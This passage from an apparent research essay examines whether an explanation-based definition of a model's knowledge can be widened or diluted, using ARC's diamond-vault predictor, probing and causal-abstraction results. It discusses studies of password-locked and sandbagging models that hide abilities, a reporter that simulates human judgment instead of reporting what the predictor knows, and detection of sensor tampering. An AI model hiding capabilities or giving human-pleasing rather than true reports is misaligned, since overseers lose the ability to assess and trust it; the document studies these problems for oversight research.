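The explanation-based definition counts a fact as known only relative to a target behaviour. Someone who thinks the predictor knows about the theft can therefore keep the definition and choose a larger target. *Widening* means adding outputs, inputs, tasks or internal states to the target behaviour, so that explaining it requires more of what the model represents. Of the six obvious ways to do this, the mildest only requires the explanation to cover more of what the predictor already does, and the most drastic no longer requires it to cover what the predictor does.

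### From one night to the whole training set

In the original toy predictor, the note is idle if the behaviour to be explained is the image on one looped night, but the explanation must include it if the behaviour is the images on all training nights, some of which show an empty pedestal.

This suggests a way to say what the predictor knows on a particular night, which the definition doesn't do by itself. We could use the whole training set to decide which representations count, and then read those representations on that night. The note counts because it explains the empty pedestals. On a looped theft night the note is on, so the predictor knows that the diamond is gone, although this doesn't affect the picture.

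The two-step rule assumes that the note is as reliable on looped nights as on live ones. This is true of the toy predictor because we built it that way. In a trained network, an error in the note on a looped night would not increase the training loss, so training would not directly correct it. The note could therefore be accurate on live nights but wrong on looped nights, which are the ones the owner worries about.

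The fact also has to matter often enough. If the camera were looped on 95% of nights, thefts on live nights would make up only 0.5% of all nights. An explanation that is allowed to leave 1% of the behaviour unexplained could then ignore the note. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, an online discussion of the Alignment Research Center's plans, suggests that there may be no sharp cutoff. It describes a procedure that builds an explanation piece by piece within a compute budget, guided by how important each thing is to explain. Whether the explanation includes a rare fact would then depend on the budget.

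Explaining more of the model's behaviour makes no difference in two cases. In the first, the camera is looped on every training night, so the training footage contains no empty pedestals to explain. The second is the copying predictor, which repeats the previous frame and has an unconnected unit that switches on when glass breaks. It produces all its training footage without using that unit.

### A second sensor

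Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate, and the toy predictor also predicts the plate's reading:

> The plate shows the diamond's weight if N = 0, and no weight if N = 1.

When the camera is always looped, reversing the note still changes none of the images, but it now changes the plate reading every night. An explanation of the two outputs together must include the note, so relative to the two together, the predictor knows about the theft.

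If the predictor was already making this prediction and we had left the plate out of the target behaviour, adding it corrects an oversight. But if someone has to train the predictor to produce the reading, the result is a different predictor, and explaining its behaviour doesn't settle what the original predictor knew.

A correct plate reading doesn't show that the predictor used the note either, since it might have worked out the reading some other way. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) reports a similar problem in systems that learn an internal model of a simulated environment and act in it. Some of these systems earned high rewards although their internal predictions went wrong within a few steps. In one system, TD-MPC2, the researchers removed the parts that estimate rewards and choose actions, and planned with the learned dynamics alone.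 Versions trained on camera images then performed much worse on two balancing tasks. The removed parts had been making up for inaccurate dynamics, so an explanation of the original success would have to include them.

Adding sensors also has a limit. If every robber replaced the diamond with a stone of the same weight, the plate would never detect a theft, and the note would be idle again. But the extra outputs needn't be readable by people. For some toy versions of the vault, the Alignment Research Center suggests training the model to also predict data about the environment in a form that people can't understand. This could make the model learn and use facts about the diamond that no ordinary sensor shows.

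Christiano also used a second sensor to specify which fact we are asking about. Suppose we define "the diamond is safe" as whatever normally makes the camera show a diamond. Many things along the causal path fit this definition. For example, nobody tried to steal the diamond, so it stayed on its pedestal, so light from it reached the lens. If the training data contains no attempted robberies, "nobody tried to steal it" fits the definition as well as "it is safe". A method that looks for abnormal reasons for the camera showing a diamond might then flag a night when a clever defence stopped a robber, even though the diamond was safe.

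With a camera and a plate, we can trace the causes of both readings backwards to find the nearest cause they share. On a quiet night, both readings are normal because the diamond is safe. On a night with a clever defence, the defence keeps the diamond safe, which again makes both readings normal. When a robber tampers with the camera and the plate, the readings still look normal, but the diamond's safety is no longer the cause.

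Tampering is also a common cause of both readings, so the method needs a way to exclude it. Christiano proposes explaining the correlation between the sensors. In the training data, the two readings vary together because the diamond's safety varies, and any good explanation of the correlation must include this link. For a new night, the method looks for an explanation that still covers the training data and accounts for each normal reading separately, but accounts for as little as possible of their agreement. If a defence worked, the explanation must include the diamond's safety, which also explains the agreement. If a robber tampered with both sensors, the explanation can attribute each reading to the tampering without including tampering as a source of correlation. The method treats the resulting unexplained agreement as a warning sign.

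The toy predictor shows what this method requires. Each reading is 1 when the diamond appears to be there and 0 otherwise. The covariance of two such readings is the probability that both equal 1, minus the product of the probabilities that each equals 1.

| Camera feed | Covariance of camera and plate |
|---|---|
| Always live | 0.90 − 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.09 |
| Looped half the time | 0.90 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.045 |
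| Always looped | 0.90 − 1 × 0.90 = 0 |

With a permanent loop, the plate still brings the note into the explanation, but we have no correlation left to use for locating "the diamond is safe". A second output can make a note count as knowledge while we still do not know what the note is about. Christiano thought the method looked plausible for simple kinds of explanation, but ARC put the method on hold until it knew more about how explanations would work.

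Explaining more of the model's behaviour would still leave out facts that affect no sensor, such as which accomplice drove the diamond away. It would also leave out the copying predictor's unit if the plate reading never changes in training. If thefts did change the reading, copying the previous one would sometimes fail, and training would favour connecting the unit to the output.

### Nights that were not in training

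The always-looped predictor still has a rule for live nights, although training never used it. On those nights, it shows an empty pedestal whenever the note records a theft, so if the target behaviour includes some of them, the explanation needs the note. Widening the target behaviour in this way works for any note whose path to the output is blocked on ordinary inputs, including a note that needs a trigger.

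The difficulty is choosing the inputs. The inputs the predictor will receive in use are an obvious choice, and the Alignment Research Center's recent plan for checking powerful models relies on a description of the relevant inputs. But the owner may not know in advance what robbers will do. Including every possible input avoids the choice, but almost any unit with a path to the output will affect it on some strange input, where the note may not track thefts at all.

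A similar problem comes up when researchers ask what a language model can do. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) says that a model has a capability if the model shows it in response to some reasonable prompt. A reasonable prompt is one that doesn't itself supply the capability. For example, a prompt that tests whether a model can translate French words may ask it to imitate a professional translator, but may not include a French–English dictionary.

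By this standard, a live night is a fair test of the toy predictor. The live feed removes the loop without giving the predictor a new way to work out that there was a theft, since its input already settled that. An input that announced the theft in some new way would be like the dictionary. The standard doesn't say how to find the right input, and as Greenblatt and colleagues point out, this makes it hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because testers might always have missed a prompt that works.

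A note with no path to any output cannot affect the predictions on any input, so the sealed note and the unit in the copying predictor stay idle on every possible night.

### Asking where the diamond is

Language models already answer questions, so it is natural to include their answers in the target behaviour. We would then explain what the model would say if asked about the diamond, along with whatever else it writes. The explanation would include the readable note even if nobody ever asks, because the second output would use the note to answer correctly.

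A model's answer may not show what it knew before the question, because the question can prompt it to work the answer out. For example, a model asked for the sum of two large numbers may calculate it on the spot. We then have to refer to the sum to explain its answer, but the model didn't represent the sum until someone asked. In the vault case, we would have to check that the answer came from the existing note and not from a fresh look at the footage.

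A predictor that doesn't already answer questions needs a reporter, and training one can make the predictor seem to know more or less than it does. A powerful reporter might learn to recognise thefts for itself from traces of the input in the predictor's activations. Its answers would be correct, but the explanation for them would be knowledge that the reporter had added.

Explaining a reporter's answers can also fail to reveal what the predictor knows. If training produces the direct translator, explaining its answers requires the predictor's note about the theft. But if training produces the human simulator, the note isn't needed, because that reporter only works out what a person would conclude from the footage.

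The same predictor would count as knowing about the theft with one reporter but not the other. Christiano and colleagues point out that training would even favour the human simulator if the people who supply the training answers sometimes make mistakes, because it reproduces those mistakes. Adding answers to the target behaviour is therefore a sounder test for a model that already answers questions than for one that needs a reporter.

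### Learning a new task

If the note has no path to any output, brief training on a new task could create one. The sealed note equals 1 on theft nights and 0 on others, so a predictor trained to report thefts could succeed by connecting that one unit to its output, probably after only a few examples. Suppose the predictor has 1,000 other on–off units that are unrelated to thefts, and the owner labels 20 nights, each equally likely to be a theft night or an ordinary night. Each unrelated unit has a one-half chance of matching the label on any night, so the chance that any of them matches all 20 is about one in a thousand (1,000/2²⁰). Twenty yes-or-no labels can be enough to pick out a fact that is already represented, but they contain far too little information to teach a complicated method for detecting thefts.

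*Fine-tuning* a model, which means training it further, can provide evidence about what it represented beforehand. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used fine-tuning to test whether a model that predicts orbits had learned the physics behind them. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of planets' positions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

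Under Newton's law, the gravitational force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model to predict this force, then searched for the formula that best matched its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One depended only on a single mass, through a cosine of a cosine. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the right law in all five samples. The model's accurate orbit predictions were therefore poor evidence that it had a representation of force it could use for a new task.

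Vafa and colleagues also tested models trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. The models' top predictions were legal moves more than 99% of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on small sets of arbitrary labels for board positions, the models tended to give the same label to different boards that allowed the same legal moves. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.458 at telling these boards apart, compared with 0.625 for boards that allowed different moves. Details of the board that don't affect the next move seem to have influenced how the models learned less than other details did.

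The earlier training still helped with tasks that depended on the whole board. When the task was to say which player had more pieces, a transformer that had learned to predict moves reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. How easily a model learns to use a fact is a matter of degree, so these results don't divide facts neatly into known and unknown.

Greenblatt and colleagues studied models that they knew had a hidden ability. They trained language models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, then fine-tuned these password-locked models without using the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations from one subject often unlocked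 others, even when each subject had its own password. In a toy task, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards.

Password-locked models resemble the note that needs a trigger more than the sealed note, because adding the password to the inputs would make the ability part of the target behaviour without new training. Fine-tuning is useful here because the tester doesn't know the password.

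Deeb and Roger (2024) studied a case closer to the sealed note in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They tested unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget certain facts. They fine-tuned the model on some of the facts it was supposed to have forgotten, then asked about others that could not be inferred from the first set, so that the test would not teach the model those answers again. For facts from the model's original training, accuracy on the second set returned to at least 88% of what the original model achieved after the same fine-tuning.

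In one experiment, researchers taught a model the birthdays of made-up people by training only the first half of its layers. They then trained only the second half to stop giving some of the answers. The first half was unchanged, so whatever it had stored about the birthdays was still there, but accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%. Fine-tuning on some of the hidden birthdays raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after the same kind of fine-tuning, so guessing can't explain the recovery.

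Later results mostly support the view that fine-tuning reveals such abilities more than it teaches them. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) unlocked eleven password-locked models without changing any weights. Moving some of the activations to values typical of runs in which the model answers properly recovered 94–101% of the hidden performance. The inserted values were the same for every question, so they couldn't have supplied the answers. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) studied models whose developers had filtered a subject out of the original training data. Those models resisted fine-tuning on the subject for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, so adding missing information seems much harder than bringing out hidden information.

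The test can still give wrong results. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained models to hide abilities and another tried to identify those models. A single correct demonstration restored full performance in all of these models, but it sometimes improved ordinary models too, so improvement alone doesn't show that anything was hidden. A failure to improve doesn't rule out hidden knowledge either. When the facts had come from a later round of training, Deeb and Roger recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy after two of the three unlearning methods. They also expect their test could miss facts hidden in separate places in a model.

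To test the vault's predictor this way, its owner would need a second predictor that lacked the note but was otherwise as similar as possible. If both learned to report thefts equally quickly, the note would have contributed little. If the predictor with the note learned much faster, that would be good evidence that it held the information beforehand. It is harder to say whether it also *knew* about the theft. Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately excluded from their definition any capability that a model shows only after fine-tuning. Counting such a capability requires a looser sense of "can" than one that only allows asking the model a question.

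### Explaining the activations too

The most drastic way to widen the target behaviour is to include the model's internal activations. The explanation then has to account for why a note is on when it is on, so it can't leave the note out. This applies to the sealed note, the unit in the copying predictor and every other note, whether or not it affects anything.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard for a faithful explanation already covers the activations, which is sensible if the aim is to understand the whole network. Using it to define knowledge, however, removes what set explanation apart from probing. A representation would count as knowledge just by being present, whereas the original definition depended on what it contributed to the model's outputs. The phrase boundaries in BERT and the colours in an untrained image network would be among the resulting false attributions of knowledge.

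This widening counts whatever the network has already computed as knowledge, but not everything that someone could decode with further computation. A complicated readout might work out the theft from traces of the footage spread over thousands of units, none of which represents a theft. An explanation could account for every one of those units without mentioning thefts, so the model would not count as knowing about the theft.

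### When a wider explanation leaves a fact out

Explaining more of the model's behaviour can solve the problem only if it adds facts without losing others, so any fact needed to explain a small set of behaviours must also be needed to explain a larger set. This is true under a strict standard. Suppose B is part of a larger behaviour B′, and no adequate explanation of B can leave out the fact P. Any adequate explanation of B′ must also explain B, so it can't leave out P either.

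The proof depends on two conditions that real explanations may not meet. One is that explaining B′ requires explaining all of B. ARC allows an explanation to miss a small fraction ε of the behaviour, and a part that was too large to miss in B may be small enough to miss in B′. In the original toy predictor, empty pedestals make up 5% of the images. If we add nine other outputs unrelated to thefts and count all ten equally, the empty pedestals make up only 0.5% of the total. With ε at 1%, an explanation of B needs the note, but an explanation of B′ doesn't.

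The Alignment Research Center gives an extreme example of the same difficulty. Suppose a billion equally important mechanisms keep the predicted diamond in place, and ε is one in a billion. An explanation can then leave out any one of them. On a night when the omitted mechanism is responsible, the method can't distinguish it from tampering. The obvious fix is to shrink ε as the target behaviour grows, or to require the explanation to cover each part of the behaviour separately, but either change makes the explanation harder to find.

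The other condition is that P appears in every adequate explanation of B, not just the best one. "The explanation" usually means the best one, perhaps the shortest, and widening the target behaviour can change which one that is. Suppose a predictor simulates atoms in detail. If the target behaviour is footage of an undisturbed diamond, the best explanation might treat the diamond as a single stable object. If it also includes footage of diamonds being cut, crushed and burned, that explanation fails, but one in terms of atoms covers all the footage. The diamond is no longer a separate item in the explanation, so the predictor seems to have lost a piece of knowledge because we asked for more of its behaviour to be explained.

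A defender could reply that the predictor still knows where the diamond is, because anyone can work that out from the atoms. That may be true, but this reply relies on what someone can read from the model, and the definition was supposed to replace that standard. To include the diamond's location as knowledge, the definition would have to count a fact as needed even when the explanation uses a more detailed description that implies it. It would then need a limit on how much work it may take to derive the fact from that description.

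Research on orbits gives a real example of two explanations for the same kind of prediction. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied to Vafa and colleagues by changing how transformers were trained on simulated orbits. Vafa and colleagues' model had split each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, and a linear readout could only roughly recover the positions from its representations of those tokens. Liu and colleagues instead gave their models continuous coordinates, added some noise during training, and varied how many earlier positions the models could see.

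| Positions the model can see | R² for the size and shape of the orbit | R² for the gravitational force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

A model given 100 positions of a planet can fit an ellipse and continue it, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did, but a model given only two has to work out the next position from local information, as in Newton's physics. Liu and colleagues concluded that the models used these two methods. That is plausible, but they measured only what linear probes could read and did not intervene on the models, so the models might also use the quantities that the probes read less well.

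The experiment compares different models, so it doesn't show one model's explanation changing as its target behaviour grows. But it does give a reason not to assume that the explanation of a single step extends to a whole orbit. Someone might explain a few next-step predictions in terms of force, then find that an ellipse explains the full set better and that force is no longer needed. Vafa and colleagues' five formulas suggest that a wider target might instead have no unified explanation and need a separate one for each part.

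### Which notes each widening reaches

Widening the target behaviour doesn't lose facts if we require the explanation to cover every part of it. With this requirement, how we should widen the target depends on why the note was idle.

| Why the note is idle | Mildest widening that reaches it | What the widening relies on |
|---|---|---|
| A loop hides the theft on this night but not on all training nights | The whole training set | The note being reliable on looped nights too |
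| A loop hides the theft from the camera on every training night | Another output, such as the plate | The predictor already using the note for that output |
| The note needs a trigger that training never supplied | Inputs from outside training | Someone finding a suitable input |
| Only an answer to a question would use the note | Answers to direct questions | The answer coming from the note |
| The note has no path to any output | Fine-tuning on a new task | Counting what the model can do after its weights change |

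Adding the activations to the target would cover all five, but it would drop the requirement that the information explain something the model does. Widening the target solves the problem for a note with a blocked path, because the predictor already has a rule for using the note and the original target was too narrow to show it. It doesn't solve the problem for the sealed note, because fine-tuning gives that note a use it didn't have, and explaining the activations counts the note without requiring any use. Someone who wants to say that the original predictor knew about the theft therefore needs a reason other than the explanation of its behaviour.

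## When does explaining more behaviour make the definition too easy to satisfy?

As we include more in the target behaviour, the explanation-based definition can stop distinguishing what a model knows from what it doesn't. We call this *dilution*. It can happen because too many facts count as known, or because the explanation no longer includes a fact that the model uses.

### The factors of 8051

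A definition of knowledge is too easy to satisfy if it counts anything a readout could extract from a model's activations as part of the model's behaviour. Suppose a language model repeats the number 8051 when asked. Most people would not conclude that the model knows that 8051 is 83 × 97. But the activations must contain the number, since the model can repeat it, and a readout could take the number from them and try dividing it by each prime in turn until it reached 83. The definition would therefore imply that every model that can repeat a number knows its factors.

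The problem is general. The *mutual information* I(T; R) is how much seeing R reduces uncertainty about T. By the data-processing inequality, processing R cannot increase this amount, so I(T; R) ≥ I(T; c(R)) for any function c.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) applied the inequality to BERT. Let S be a sentence and T some grammatical property of its words. BERT computes its activations from the sentence, so I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)). If no two sentences produce the same activations, someone could also work out the sentence from the activations, so I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; S). BERT's activations then contain exactly as much information about T as the sentence does, whatever BERT has learned.

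The result assumes that different sentences produce different activations, which would almost always be true if activations had unlimited precision. Real networks round their numbers, so the result is only approximate for them, but it applies even to untrained networks with random weights.

In the vault example, the toy predictor's input determines whether there was a theft. Any activations that preserve the input therefore carry all 0.469 bits of information about thefts, even in a predictor that has no note. Similarly, a number determines its prime factors. The 21 two-digit primes make 210 products of two different primes. If the input is equally likely to be any of these products, there are 7.7 bits of uncertainty about the factors before seeing the number and none afterwards.

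Pimentel and colleagues also measured how much information they could extract with the most powerful probes they could train. They compared a multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed list of numbers regardless of the rest of the sentence. BERT provided more information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages, and at most 12% more about grammatical relations between words. In some languages the estimate for BERT was lower than for fastText. The actual amount can't be lower, so the probes must have missed something. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should study how easy information is to extract, and said that nobody had yet defined this well.

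### When any algorithm fits any network

A defender of the wider definition could reply that the readout did the factoring. An explanation of what the readout prints has to mention the model's representation of the number, but the model does not represent the factors. To rely on this reply, we need a way to tell what a model represents.

Causal abstraction is one such way. Researchers propose a step-by-step algorithm and an *alignment map*, which translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. They change a variable in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and compare the outputs. If the outputs always match, the network counts as implementing the algorithm.

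A model that only copies numbers can pass this test for an algorithm that factors them. Suppose the algorithm factors a number and then multiplies the two factors. The alignment map translates the model's activations for 8051 into 83 and 97. If we change 83 to 89 and translate back, we get the activations for 8633, so the model writes 8633. The algorithm gives the same output, because 89 × 97 = 8633. The outputs match for any pair of primes, but only because the alignment map does the factoring.

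Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a much more general result. If the alignment map can be any reversible function, any algorithm can be matched to any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
- Every layer could produce any of the possible outputs, given the right activations.
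- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
- The network gives the right answers to the task.

The proof shows only that a suitable map exists, so the team also tried to find one by training. They used the task in which a model must name Mary as the person John gives a drink to. With flexible maps, they matched an algorithm for this task to language models with random weights, and the outputs agreed 100% of the time. Those models had learned nothing and did not even meet the last condition. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only when the model was fully trained, and their success roughly tracked how well the model could do the task.

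The flexible maps did poorly on test sentences with names that had not appeared in training. Testing on new cases can therefore expose a map that has memorised its training examples. Such a test wouldn't expose the factoring map, which works on new numbers because it contains a method for factoring them.

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists three other safeguards, which it says reduce the problem without eliminating it: using separate parts of the network for separate variables, penalising maps that ignore causal influences, and changing several variables at once. The first would exclude the factoring map as described, because both factors depend on the same activations. But someone could get around it by treating the pair of factors as a single variable.

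A reporter has similar freedom in how it interprets words. In logic, a sentence is true or false only under an interpretation, and any consistent set of sentences is true under some interpretation. Suppose the owner's training answers call the diamond safe whenever the picture shows it. In the toy predictor, a reporter could fit these answers by interpreting "the diamond is safe" as "L = 1 or N = 0", the condition for predicting a picture of a diamond. Under that interpretation, the sentence would be true even on a night when the camera is looped and the diamond is gone.

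Christiano and colleagues expected this problem to be worst when a human concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the predictor's activations. A reporter could then effectively "make up" the structure people are looking for. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes an extreme case, in which the reporter uses the predictor's activations only as a random seed for choosing a story that fits the footage. Its answers depend on the activations but reveal nothing about what the predictor represents.

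We can exclude false answers by requiring known facts to be true. This doesn't help with the factors of 8051, because the readout's answer is correct.

### How a fact in use can drop out

If an explanation may miss a small share ε of the behaviour, then expanding the behaviour to be explained can also make the definition exclude a fact that the predictor uses. Suppose ε is 0.5%, the camera is always looped, and the predictor forecasts 1,000 equally weighted sensors, of which only the pressure plate depends on the theft note. An explanation that omits the note still covers 99.9% of the behaviour, so by the definition the predictor does not know about thefts, even though it uses the note every night.

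With 199 sensors, the plate would make up 0.503% of the behaviour, and the explanation would need the note. Adding a thermometer on the roof as the 200th sensor would lower the plate's share to exactly 0.5%, and the predictor would no longer count as knowing about thefts.

The result is even stranger if each of the 1,000 forecasts depends on a different fact. An explanation then has to include at least 995 of the facts, but it can omit any five. No particular fact is necessary, so by the definition the predictor knows none of the 1,000 facts.

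Scoring each sensor separately avoids this. Suppose the explanation must account for at least 99.5% of each sensor's forecasts. Without the note, it could include the claim that the plate always shows the diamond's weight, but that is correct on only 90% of nights. The explanation must therefore include the note, even if we add a million other sensors.

We still have to decide what counts as a separate behaviour, because the explanation could leave out the note again if thefts happened on only 0.4% of nights. We could score theft nights separately, but only if we already knew that thefts were worth separating. We could also score every forecast on every night separately, but then the explanation would have to cover all of them, which is the same as setting ε to zero.

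The Alignment Research Center's method for flagging abnormal outputs needs an ε above zero. The training data may contain a few cases where the diamond looks safe for a bad reason, such as tampering, and ARC wants ε to be larger than the share of such cases so that an explanation of normal behaviour can leave tampering out. The method therefore drops rare facts deliberately, but a definition of knowledge should keep a rare fact if the model uses it, so the same ε is unlikely to suit both purposes.

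ARC also warns against letting explanations leave out arbitrary cases. It wants the parts of an explanation to resemble terms in a sum, each either included or left out. Otherwise, someone could always meet the threshold with an explanation that excludes the disputed case. For example, an explanation could include the theft note for every night except the night of the robbery.

### Five ways to limit what counts

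A good limit should rule out knowledge of the factors of 8051 when a model has only repeated the number. It should also lead to a defensible verdict on the sealed theft note, which the predictor computes but cannot use.

| Limit | Does the sealed note count? | Do the factors of 8051 count? | What someone has to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple readouts, checked with a control task | Yes | No | How simple the readout must be, and which control to use |
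| Information usable within a computing budget | Yes | Only if the budget allows factoring | The budget |
| A cap on fine-tuning data | Yes | Probably, if the model can already factor | The number of examples and the training method |
| A list of behaviours fixed in advance | No | Only if the list includes a task that needs them | The list |
| A requirement that the model computed the fact | Yes | No | How to recognise a computed fact |

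Only the fixed list still requires a known fact to help explain something the model does. The other limits either restrict how someone may extract a fact or depend on whether the model worked it out, so a note that the model never uses can count as knowledge under them.

### Simple readouts and control tasks

Linear probes are too simple to factor numbers, but they can memorise answers. Suppose a model represents each of the 210 products with a separate unit. A linear probe could learn from its training data which factors go with which unit, and the model would then seem to know the factors.

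In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this. In a control task, each distinct word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears, so a probe can learn the labels only by memorising them. They defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. They tested this measure on probes trained to identify 45 parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model.

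| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units was the most accurate, but it could memorise random labels almost as well as it could identify parts of speech. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence about what ELMo represents. Even the linear probe could memorise many of the random labels.

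A control task for the factors of 8051 would assign a random pair of primes to each number. The linear probe could learn these pairs as easily as the real factors, so its selectivity would be close to zero and the factors would not count as knowledge. A probe that reads only the theft note could not match random labels for different nights, so the note would count.

Pimentel and colleagues criticise control tasks because memorising is part of learning a language, so they see no reason to penalise a probe for it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that one method scored 74.48% on random parts of speech. This would make it the least selective of the methods compared, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that activations cannot already encode the answers to a control task. In fact, activations that identify a word contain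 enough information to determine its random label.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative that needs less tuning of the probe. It measures how long a message must be to convey the labels to someone who already has the activations. The message can be short if the fact is easy to extract.

Selectivity is still in use, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it as a way to check probes. Recent work also adapts the control to the shortcut a probe might be taking. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which of a model's activations would work when patched into another run. Activations from early in the model's written reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control shuffled the labels among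 activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main results scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Similarly, if most thefts happened after midnight, the vault's owner could shuffle the theft labels among nights with the same clock reading.

Simple readouts can also miss facts that a model represents. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes small networks that repeat sequences of symbols using non-linear "onion" representations. The paper reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly, so allowing only linear readouts may exclude little in practice. But if the vault's predictor tracked atoms, finding the diamond might take a very complicated readout, and a strict limit on complexity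 would exclude the fact the owner cares about most.

A linear readout also doesn't guarantee that the model uses the information being read. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it is much like the sealed note. The model also has a direction in its activations that makes the next verb singular or plural. A linear map can combine the neuron and this direction into one variable, in much the same way as the misleading patch in GPT-2 Small. Swapping that variable between sentences then changes the verb as if the model used plural verbs for women.

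The team found a map that produced this effect in Pythia-1B without adding a neuron. In Llama 3.1 8B, a similar map seemed to locate the carried 1 in two-digit addition. Removing the two dimensions involved reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. The model probably was not relying on those two dimensions to add, although other parts of it might have compensated for their removal.

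*Parasite Features* also shows how to detect such cases. When the map captured real subject-verb agreement, the activations for singular and plural subjects already lay in regions that produced the matching verbs. In the spurious cases, both kinds of input lay in a region that left the output unchanged, and only the intervention moved them out of it. Checking where activations lie before the intervention is a better test of use than checking whether a linear map exists.

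### Information that a limited reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the limit into the measure of information. Let V be the set of prediction methods that a reader can use. The reader's uncertainty about Y after seeing X is the lowest average loss that any method in V can achieve:

> H_V(Y | X) = inf_{f ∈ V} E[−log f\[x\](y)]

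Here f\[x\](y) is the probability that method f gives to the true value y after seeing x. The usable information is the amount by which seeing X reduces this uncertainty:

> I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

The symbol ∅ means that the reader sees nothing. If V contains every possible method, this quantity is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, processing can increase usable information. An encrypted message contains the same information as the original text, but an ordinary reader can use it only after decryption. Usable information also depends on which variable is being predicted from the other, because some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. For example, it is easy to multiply two large primes but hard to recover them from their product.

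A reader who can see only the theft note gets all 0.469 bits about thefts. The result for the factors depends on the reader's computation budget. A reader who can do 23 divisions gets all 7.7 bits for 8051, while the factors of a 600-digit number would need far more computation. Even a reader who sees only the last digit of a product gets about 2.0 bits, because an ending such as 1 rules out most pairs of primes. Excluding the factors of 8051 would require a very small budget, which might also exclude facts that take some work to read from a model.

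*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version for single cases, which compares how well the reader predicts one outcome with and without the information. On a theft night, the note is worth −log₂ 0.1, or 3.3 bits. On an ordinary night, it is worth only 0.15 bits, because the reader already expected no theft.

A conditional measure in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) seems better suited to the factors. It measures what a representation lets a reader use beyond what another variable already provides. If we choose the model's input as that variable, a model that only copies 8051 scores zero whatever the budget, because it has made the factors no easier to find. If thefts are hard to detect in the raw input, the sealed note scores highly because the predictor has already detected them. The measure would probably also exclude the colours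 in an untrained image network, since a simple reader could get them from the pixels.

But this measure detects only what the model has made easier to find, so it can miss other facts that the model represents. If the footage clearly shows the robber taking the diamond, even a limited reader may not need the note, so the note scores close to zero. A powerful enough reader would never need it.

A computing budget can also favour the wrong kind of reporter. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising reporters for being complicated or slow, but in some cases the human simulator is simpler and faster than the direct translator, so the penalty would favour it.

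### Limits on training data and fixed lists

Limiting the number of training examples makes it harder for a readout to learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on 4,000 or 400 sentences instead of about 40,000. This improved selectivity for parts of speech but made the probes significantly less accurate at identifying grammatical relations.

The sealed note would pass a limit of 20 labelled nights, because 20 were enough to pick it out from 1,000 unrelated units. Whether the factors would pass depends on what the model can already do. A model that can factor small numbers might need only a few examples to start giving the factors of every number it sees. We would then credit it with knowing the factors of 8051 even though it had not worked them out when it repeated the number. A model that could not factor would probably not learn how from 20 examples.

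However, trying each prime in turn is a short procedure, and a learner that strongly favoured short programs might find it from very little data. A limit on data therefore does not limit how much a readout computes. One suggestion in online discussions of ELK is to cap the length of the readout program plus the logarithm of its running time.

Any limit of this kind has to apply to a range of cases. For 8051 alone, the program "print 83 and 97" is shorter and faster than any method of factoring, and it gives the right answer without using the model. Someone therefore has to decide which other numbers the readout must handle.

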